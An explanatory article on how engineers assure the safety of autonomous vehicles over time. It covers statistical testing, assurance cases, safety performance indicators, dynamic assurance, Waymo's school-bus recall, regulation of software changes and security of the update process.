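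Now suppose that 1 per cent of each channel's failures affect all three, for example on a wet, reflective road. These shared failures cause most of the system's failures, so each channel can be allowed to fail only once in 100,000 hours, and the test takes 300,000 hours. The saving in test time is now a hundredfold, so in this model the factor in BMW's claim corresponds to channels that share no more than about 1 per cent of their failures.

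Engineers also need evidence for that share. To be 95 per cent confident that it is below 1 per cent, they would have to observe 299 channel failures and find that none was shared. Three channels that each fail once in 100,000 hours would take ten million hours to produce that many failures, which removes most of the saving. Engineers can provoke failures faster in simulation or on difficult recordings, but they then have to show that the provoked failures are shared as often as those on the road.

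*Extreme value methods* use near misses in place of collisions. Engineers record how close each encounter came to a collision, fit a curve to the closest ones, and extend the curve to the point of contact. Suppose the cars have 1,000 encounters per million kilometres with less than 1.5 seconds left before a collision. The theory says that the share of these encounters that come closer by a further *y* seconds is approximately

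(1 + ξ*y*/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale of the curve and ξ its shape. If σ is 0.15 seconds and ξ is practically zero, the formula predicts one collision in 22 million kilometres, and the cars easily meet the limit of one in 3.85 million. If ξ is 0.1 instead, it predicts one in a million kilometres, and the cars fail. Engineers would need data on a great many near misses to tell these two values of ξ apart.

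The extrapolation also assumes that collisions develop in the same way as near misses. A car that brakes late for vehicles ahead will have many near misses before it hits one, but a car that does not recognise a person lying in the road may hit someone without having had any. For a similar reason, Zhao and colleagues do not accept the trend in disengagements (occasions when a human driver takes over) as direct support for a decision about safety, though they accept it as a tool for planning a test programme.

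### Doubting the tests themselves

All these calculations treat each recorded pass as a real one. Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, use *subjective logic* to allow for doubt about the tests. An opinion in this logic divides a total of 1 into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. After *r* passes and *s* failures, these are

belief = *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief = *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2), uncertainty = 2/(*r* + *s* + 2)

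More tests reduce the uncertainty, but only about this set of tests. A second opinion expresses how far to trust the tests, since some may be labelled wrongly or the set may not represent real traffic. Combining the two opinions turns part of the belief and disbelief back into uncertainty. In experiments with traffic-sign recognition, Herd and Burton found that the usual single figures tended to overstate a model's performance.

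Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) use the logic to judge whether such results satisfy a safety requirement. In an example from this line of work, a component passes 39,800 of 40,000 tests, or 99.5 per cent. If the tests were fully reliable, the true rate would almost certainly be within 0.1 percentage points of that figure. Adjusting for label errors and for how well the data represent real conditions lowers the estimate to 98.76 per cent and puts the lower bound below the target, which the component had appeared to meet comfortably. Running more tests of the same kind would not have helped, because they would have raised the same doubts about the labels and the data.

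A little distrust is enough to cause such a drop. The usual default counts uncertain evidence as half a pass and half a failure, so 98.5 per cent trust in the tests reduces 99.5 per cent to 98.76. That default is reasonable for a component that may fail once in a hundred times, but useless for a claim of one failure in ten million hours, which even a tiny amount of distrust would outweigh. The trust figures are also judgements, so the method is better at showing where an argument is weak than how safe the component is. *CUBICS* (2026) combines subjective logic with Bayesian updating and keeps a separate failure probability for each driving situation, so plentiful evidence from sunny motorways cannot make up for a lack of it in fog.

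Doubt about a whole safety argument has the same effect. Strigini (2025) takes an analysis that claims one mishap in ten million missions and gives it a 90 per cent chance of being right. If the probability could be one in a hundred when the analysis is wrong, the assessor should believe

0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³

The claim is now ten thousand times weaker, and improving it to one in a billion would make no difference. A backup claim that holds even if the main argument fails does help. If the engineers had other grounds to be sure of one in ten thousand, the total would drop to about one in 100,000. Strigini adds that operation without surprises, under strict monitoring, also rightly reduces the doubt.

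Missing detail in the records can mislead a careful assessor. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that either allows a manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. If the log records a failure but not its type, even a deliberately cautious use of the data can give dangerously optimistic results.

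It may be hard to find out which kind of failure occurred. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, nobody can observe whether the car would have crashed without braking. Engineers have to infer that from the recorded data, and the answer depends on how they model the other drivers. Salako and Muhammad recommend that developers log each decision with the software version, the inputs and the driving conditions. These logs would also help an assessor decide which records still apply after an update.

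### Looking for reasons to disbelieve

People who build an assurance case want it to succeed, so they notice evidence for it more readily than evidence against it. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes a stricter kind of case, in which building the case includes searching for objections, called *defeaters*. One kind of defeater undercuts the evidence, for example by showing that the tests used an earlier version of the system. Another kind rebuts the claim with evidence that it is false.

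They also ask whether each piece of evidence can distinguish the claim from its opposite, the *counterclaim*. One measure they recommend compares how likely the evidence *e* would be if the claim *c* were true with how likely it would be if *c* were false:

(P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not *c*)) / (P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | not *c*))

Suppose the delivery company installs new camera software and claims that it detects people in fog as well as the old software did. The new version passes every test that the old one passed. If none of these tests includes fog, software that had become worse in fog would be just as likely to pass them. If the probability of passing is 0.9 whether the claim is true or false, the measure is zero. If the company adds fog tests that worse software would pass only one time in ten, the measure rises to 0.8. Bloomfield and Rushby don't expect engineers to calculate such figures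 in most cases. Estimates of low, medium or high are enough to identify evidence that would be equally likely if the claim were false.

Assurance 2.0 also aims to make doubts in the reasoning easier to find. In many assurance cases, the subclaims only suggest the main claim. In Assurance 2.0, they should imply it wherever possible, and engineers must mark and examine any step where they do not. For example, "The new version is no worse because it passed the old tests" is a valid step only with the further claim that the old tests cover everything the update could have affected. Stating that claim explicitly makes it plain that it is doubtful for a retrained network.

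The case is finished when its developers have dealt with every objection, or defeater, they know of and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Small doubts may remain if someone has examined and accepted them. Like a hazard analysis, this depends on people thinking of the right objections, and counting the ones they have answered does not show that they have. Herd and Burton mention an earlier method that scores a claim at three-fifths if engineers have eliminated three of five defeaters. They warn that this score does not mean 60 per cent confidence, and the remaining two may be the ones that matter.

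### What the driverless fleets have shown

When Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2020, Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads. According to the company's own safety data, its cars had driven 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of September 2025, with far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. That is enough driving to assess ordinary collisions by counting them, without elaborate statistics.

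The evidence on deaths is weaker. At the rate for American drivers that Zhao and colleagues use, 127 million miles would produce about 1.4 fatal events, so a fleet as dangerous as those drivers would have a one in four chance of having none. The comparison is also rough, because the American average includes fast rural roads, while robotaxis have driven mostly in cities. The miles also come from many software releases, and an assessor who counts them all as evidence for the current release has to believe that no update made the cars less safe. In the fatality example, 1 per cent of doubt about a single update added 19 million miles to the driving needed.

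The mileage record provides much weaker evidence about rare conditions. Suppose a certain kind of flooding affects one mile in 100,000. The fleet would have driven 1,270 miles in it. If nothing went wrong, the company could claim, with 95 per cent confidence, at least 420 miles between failures in such floods. The record provides no evidence about conditions that the cars have never met.

The power cut in San Francisco came less than three months after those 127 million miles. No one could have predicted what happened from a crash record, because a car that waits at a dark junction and blocks an ambulance has not crashed. The cars in the affected area were not independent tests either, since they all relied on the same remote staff that evening. Waymo has since changed when its cars ask for confirmation, so even the dark signals they crossed without trouble now count for less, because those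 crossings are evidence about an earlier version.

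## Keeping the assurance case valid in operation

A safety case that is correct when a system enters service can be false a year later, even if nobody made a mistake in writing it. Suppose the delivery van's case was sound in January. In March the city allows electric scooters on the pavement, so people reach crossings faster than the case assumed. In May the developer releases new camera software. In July the company starts sending the vans out at night, and in September somebody publishes a way to blind their cameras with a cheap laser. Any of these changes could make an assumption in the case false. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), the report of a series of American workshops, concludes that assurance is "not once and for all", because an argument is useful only in the context it was written for.

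In TIGARS, Bloomfield and colleagues claim both that a vehicle is safe enough to deploy and that it will continue to meet its requirements. They divide the second claim into three parts: the agreed changes must be adequate, the developers must implement them, and the organisation must notice when a change is needed and hold somebody accountable for it.

This second claim concerns the people and procedures around the van, so tests of the van cannot support it. An assessor would have to find out, for example, who reads the vans' incident reports and whether that person can stop the fleet on a Sunday. Bloomfield and colleagues left the details to further research and expected learned components to be particularly difficult.

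### One assumption, from record to new argument

The van's rule for crossings illustrates what the work involves. At 10 metres per second, the van starts braking 14.5 metres away, a distance that includes a 2-metre margin and assumes a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared.

The engineers first record the assumption in a form that data could contradict: "When the van requests braking of 4 metres per second squared, it brakes less hard than requested in at most one stop in 1,000." They also record that the case uses this assumption in the crossing rule and in the distance at which the safety monitor intervenes.

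Next they choose to measure weak stops, which the vans can count. A stop is weak if the van requests a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared and achieves less. Gentler stops are excluded because they reveal little about the tyres' grip.

The measurement needs a threshold. If 500 vans each make 20 such stops a day, the assumption allows an average of ten weak stops a day. The company decides to investigate if there are more than 20 in a day. If weak stops occur independently and exactly at the permitted rate, chance alone will trigger an investigation about once in 630 days. If the rate doubles, the company will notice after two or three days on average. A fleet of 50 vans would need more than three weeks, because it takes ten days to make as many stops as the larger fleet makes in one. Weak stops also cluster on icy mornings, so in practice there will be more false alarms.

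On a cold day in November, the fleet reports 34 weak stops. None happened at a crossing, so no van entered one. An engineer finds that 29 of the stops came from 100 vans with a new make of tyre, which grips poorly below five degrees and allows a deceleration of only 3 metres per second squared. At 10 metres per second, these vans need 16.7 metres to stop, so the margin would not have kept them out of a crossing.

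Until it has a permanent solution, the company limits those vans to 8 metres per second in cold weather, which lets them stop within the old distance. It then changes the software so that the vans assume the weaker braking and start to brake 18.7 metres before a crossing. After that, it removes the speed limit.

Finally, the engineers have to argue the case again. The crossing rule holds if the sensors can judge a crossing from 18.7 metres away. The safety monitor used the same braking assumption as the rule, so with 30 metres of visibility the highest speed from which these vans can stop in time falls from 41 to 37 kilometres per hour. Correcting only the crossing rule would have left the monitor intervening too late. The new assumption also needs checking. If the 100 vans make 3,000 stops in cold weather, which takes two days, and none is weaker than 3 metres per second squared, the company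 can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 1,000 cold-weather stops will be weaker than that.

### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, requires developers to monitor their safety cases in this way. It calls the measurements *safety performance indicators*. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines one as a measured value compared with a threshold and tied to a claim in the safety case. If the value breaches the threshold, the claim is false. The number of weak stops therefore becomes an indicator only when somebody sets the limit of 20 and links it to the braking assumption. How smoothly the van corners is usually not an indicator, because no safety claim depends on it.

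A single vehicle often cannot detect a breach of the limits set in the assurance case. If the case allows one incident of a certain kind per 100 million kilometres, an incident involving one van may be the one allowed. Only the fleet's record can show whether such incidents are happening too often.

Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) describe how UL 4600 uses indicators in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*. *Lagging* indicators count past harm, such as collisions. *Leading* indicators, such as weak stops or unexpected activations of a fallback, can warn of harm before it occurs. UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone. Developers must link each measurement to the configuration that produced it, and when they update the software they must consider whether the indicators also need updating. If the delivery company had kept counting every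 stop below 4 metres per second squared after its change, the alarm would have gone off on most cold days and staff would have learned to ignore it.

Ratiu and colleagues then list eleven weaknesses in the argument for indicators. For example, a claim can be false while its indicator stays within the threshold, a large safety case has too many claims to monitor them all, and a warning may come too late for anyone to act. They propose further indicators that monitor the first set. One would report any system-level loss that occurred without a prior warning from a lower-level indicator. This would help a company improve its indicators, but only after a loss that may have hurt someone. Ratiu and colleagues present initial work without fleet data and note that the difficulties of using indicators on a large scale are not well studied.

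### Recalculating the risk

Engineers can tell from a breached threshold which claim is false, but not how much the risk has grown. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) connects indicators to a risk model so that engineers can recalculate the risk from operational data. Denney and Pai call the result *dynamic assurance*, meaning continued, justified confidence that the risk has not risen above the approved level.

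One example is an aircraft that taxis itself along a runway, using a neural network that estimates the aircraft's position from camera images. A failover has to disengage the network if it can no longer be trusted. The failover worked in 24 of 32 flight tests, a reliability of 0.75, and the chosen limit is two failures in ten taxi operations. The operator then lets the network stay in control for longer to clear the runway sooner. The failover now fails in four of ten operations by the original definition of failure.

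Combining the tests with the new data gives a reliability of 30/42, or 0.71. Runway markings also appear to be obscured more often than expected. Together, these changes raise the estimated probability of running off the side of the runway by about half, from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000, which is too little to change the official risk category. If the operator also delays emergency braking, the probability rises to 24 in 100,000, fifteen times the original figure, even though there may not have been an accident yet. Denney and Pai use the term *practical drift* for this gradual relaxing of safeguards, in which each step looks harmless because nothing goes wrong.

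The figures are only illustrative, but they show two problems. A failover exactly as reliable as in the tests would breach the limit of two failures in ten 47 per cent of the time, so the alarm would mean little. The combined estimate also gives the old tests full weight, although the operator has changed the failover. The ten new operations alone suggest a reliability of 0.6. More data would solve the first problem, but the second requires a judgement about how much of the old evidence still applies.

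Other researchers have extended the idea to systems that change themselves. Bloomfield and colleagues explain that in the Assured Autonomy programme, run by the US defence agency DARPA, an assurance case contains conditional evidence from development, which measurements from the running system later replace. *Perpetual assurance*, a term from research on self-adaptive software, means that people and the system itself both produce evidence throughout the system's life. In ENTRUST, a method by Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues (2018), engineers prepare most of the assurance case beforehand. When the system selects a new configuration, software checks it mathematically and adds the result to the case. The checks worked when the researchers tried them on a simulated underwater vehicle and a prototype currency-trading system, but they depend on the stored models being right.

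The *change accommodation* view of IEC 62853 covers the organisation's side, including its response to unanticipated changes. The TIGARS team developed a mathematical model of a life cycle in which a product reaches the next stage only with evidence that it meets that stage's conditions. For example, new camera software would reach the vans only with its test results and approvals. After a failure, one group could restore the service while another developed a version that would not fail the same way. In 2020 the team had formulated the model, but the framework for the evidence and the platform for using it were still plans.

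None of these works reports results from vehicles in public service. For those, the best-documented case comes from a company's dealings with its regulator.

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025 some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them. Waymo described the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

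| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do |
| 22 September | Field monitoring records a car that slows to 5 miles an hour for a school bus and then passes it, the first known case |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to release a fix outside the normal schedule |
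| 5 to 17 November | The fix reaches all affected cars in stages |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall, which covers 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo car passes another school bus in Austin, Texas |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the fix was adequate |

Waymo had designed its cars not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. This feature caused no known trouble with school buses until the August release, which changed the prediction method. The software could then classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as obstructing the bus, and make it drive on. The feature had depended on the assumption that a car waiting for a school bus would not be classified this way. If engineers had recorded that assumption, anyone changing the prediction method would have had a reason to test it.

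Monitoring found the first case about a week after Waymo had deployed the release widely, even though the car had received no citation. But the fix then took 44 days to reach the first cars and 56 to reach all of them. Police or school authorities issued 12 citations for this behaviour in that period. Waymo reported no collisions.

Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop running its cars near schools while children were boarding and leaving buses. According to The Robot Report, the district counted five violations after Waymo had assured it that software updates would solve the problem. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company considered its fixes sufficient and declined to suspend service. When Waymo found in 2026 that its cars might slow down for a flooded lane on a faster road but not stop, however, it tightened its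 weather restrictions and updated its maps while it was still developing a remedy, NHTSA records. Restricting service first is more cautious, especially when a company does not yet know whether its fix works.

The Austin incident in January shows how hard that can be to establish. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. The car stopped for the bus and sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

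In this incident the car acted on a wrong answer from a person. A company that counted only cases of the original fault could have recorded the repair as successful, even though children boarding a bus faced the same danger. The indicator should therefore count every time a car illegally passes a school bus, whatever the reason.

In November 2026, NHTSA said that most of the violations it had identified happened after Waymo reported the fix complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). This rules out the claim that the cars now always wait for school buses, but it does not show that the fix achieved nothing, because the period after the fix may have been much longer than the two months before it. If there were ten violations in those two months and 20 in the ten months after, two-thirds would have come after the fix,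 yet the monthly rate would have fallen from five to two. To measure the effect, NHTSA would need the number of school buses the cars encountered under each software version.

Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). This is encouraging but weak evidence, because schools close for much of the summer and the first known violation had not led to a citation. NHTSA's query is a request for answers and not yet a finding.

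### Who may approve a change

Waymo's committee and board decided on the fix and the recall, and the company did not need a regulator's permission to update its cars. Whatever the law requires, a company should make it easier to impose restrictions than to relax them. The engineer on duty at the delivery company should be able to slow the vans down at once. Lifting the speed limit or releasing new software should require approval from someone who did not develop the change and can refuse it.

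When a product is updated frequently, reviewing every update delays safety improvements, but if regulators review none, the product in use may soon bear little resemblance to the one they approved. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers makers of medical devices a compromise, the *predetermined change control plan*, in which the maker describes the planned modifications, how it will develop and test them, and their expected benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan with the device, the maker can carry out those changes without a new submission. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022. The FDA issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

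Suppose a hospital alarm warns of blood infections. A plan could allow its maker to retrain it on data from new hospitals, as long as it still detects at least 90 per cent of infections in a fixed test. The plan could not allow the alarm to start prescribing antibiotics, because that would be a new intended use. The guidance covers updates a device makes automatically as well as those its developer makes.

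The EU AI Act applies a similar principle to high-risk systems. A *substantial modification* requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements. Changes to systems that continue to learn do not count as substantial if the provider specified them in advance and documented them for the first assessment. Unlike the FDA's procedure, this does not always involve an outside reviewer, since providers of some high-risk systems may assess their own systems. As of December 2026, the obligations did not yet apply to high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act originally set August 2027 as the starting date for these products, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to August 2028 at the latest.

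The AI Act leaves road vehicles mostly to vehicle law, which differs between jurisdictions in who decides.

| Rules | Approval of changes | Monitoring in service | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulations 156 (software updates) and 157 (automated lane keeping) | The manufacturer needs an approved process for updates, and an extension of its approval if an update affects what the authority approved | The manufacturer monitors safety-relevant incidents and reports critical ones | In force since 2021 in countries that apply them |
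| EU Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 (fully automated vehicles) | An approval authority must extend the approval for relevant changes | The manufacturer reports safety-relevant events to the authorities | In force since 2022 |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The government authorises vehicles and can change, suspend or withdraw the authorisation | The government must monitor general performance and publish reports | Passed in May 2024, with the full scheme planned for the second half of 2027 |
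| US federal rules | The manufacturer certifies its own vehicles and needs no prior approval for updates | The manufacturer reports certain crashes and any safety defects, and NHTSA can investigate and order a recall | In force |

In January 2026 a UN working party endorsed a draft global regulation on automated driving that would require a safety case and in-service reporting.

The American approach allowed Waymo to deliver its fix without waiting for an authority's approval, but it also allowed the August release that caused the fault. Prior approval might not have stopped that release. Unless the safety case recorded what depended on prediction, a reviewer might have seen only an improvement in prediction.

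A predetermined plan would suit some of the delivery company's changes. The company could agree in advance that it may reduce the assumed braking to any value between 2 and 4 metres per second squared, provided the vans pass a set of stopping tests and the engineers update the monitor. That plan would cover the change for the new tyres but not the start of night deliveries.

### Attacks on the update process

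The update server that lets a company repair 500 vans overnight could also be used to damage them all overnight. An attacker who gains control of the server does not have to break into each van, because the vans are designed to accept what it sends. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore extend the claim of future trustworthiness: the process for adapting the system must account for deliberate attacks as well as ordinary changes, and it must withstand attacks on itself.

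An attacker can cause harm without sending false software. Blocking a genuine fix leaves a known weakness in place. Suppressing reports of weak stops would keep the braking indicator below its threshold, while inventing reports could make the company ground a healthy fleet. An attacker may also be able to plant misleading examples in the training data for learned components. The developer would then train a component on those examples, approve it and release it with a valid digital signature.

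UN Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to protect updates against tampering. A company can require signatures from two people and release an update to five vans, then 50, then all of them. These precautions slow the release. Waymo's staged release took 12 days, and when a fault is urgent, each day of staging leaves some vehicles unrepaired. Being able to return to the previous version helps if an update goes wrong, but an attacker could use this to restore a version with a known security hole.

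The update process also changes as the company replaces servers, suppliers and staff, so Bloomfield and colleagues would apply the same approach to it, with its own assumptions and checks. They also recommend reviewing the hazard analysis periodically, after any update to a safety-related component, and when new information about threats appears.

### Late warnings, private data and unforeseen changes

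Indicators often react only after something has gone wrong. Waymo's monitoring, for example, detected the school-bus violations only once cars had begun to pass buses. Leading indicators help where a failure has a measurable precursor, as weak braking does. They help less when a car confidently makes a wrong decision, because nothing unusual may happen until it acts. Testing an update against recorded encounters can reveal some of those decisions before release. For the rest, the operator can limit how often the mistake recurs by quickly restricting the service.

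A more serious difficulty is that the operator holds most of the data. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) attributes the first investigation to media reports. It began almost four weeks after Waymo's own monitoring had recorded a violation. Federal crash reporting does not cover a car that passes a bus without hitting anyone. On 24 November 2025, a week after the fix had reached every car, an NHTSA official emailed Waymo to ask whether it had implemented one (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). The public still cannot see how many incidents NHTSA identified, because the regulator's summary treats the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

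Austin could challenge the company's assurances because its buses had their own cameras. Such independent measurements are valuable even if they cover only a small part of the fleet's driving, because an assessor can compare them with the operator's figures. Regulators could also require operators to report violations that do not result in a crash, along with the number of relevant encounters and the software version. Some details may deserve commercial protection, but people outside the company need the number of encounters to calculate the violation rate.

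Plans agreed in advance cover only changes that somebody foresaw, which is acceptable if every other change goes to a reviewer. The greater risk is that a change appears to fall within the plan but has effects outside it. For example, a plan for Waymo's prediction software might have permitted any release that predicted other road users' movements more accurately. The August release could have met that condition and still made cars drive past stopped school buses. The plan's tests should therefore cover both the changed component's performance and what the whole vehicle must do, such as waiting until a school bus retracts its stop arm.
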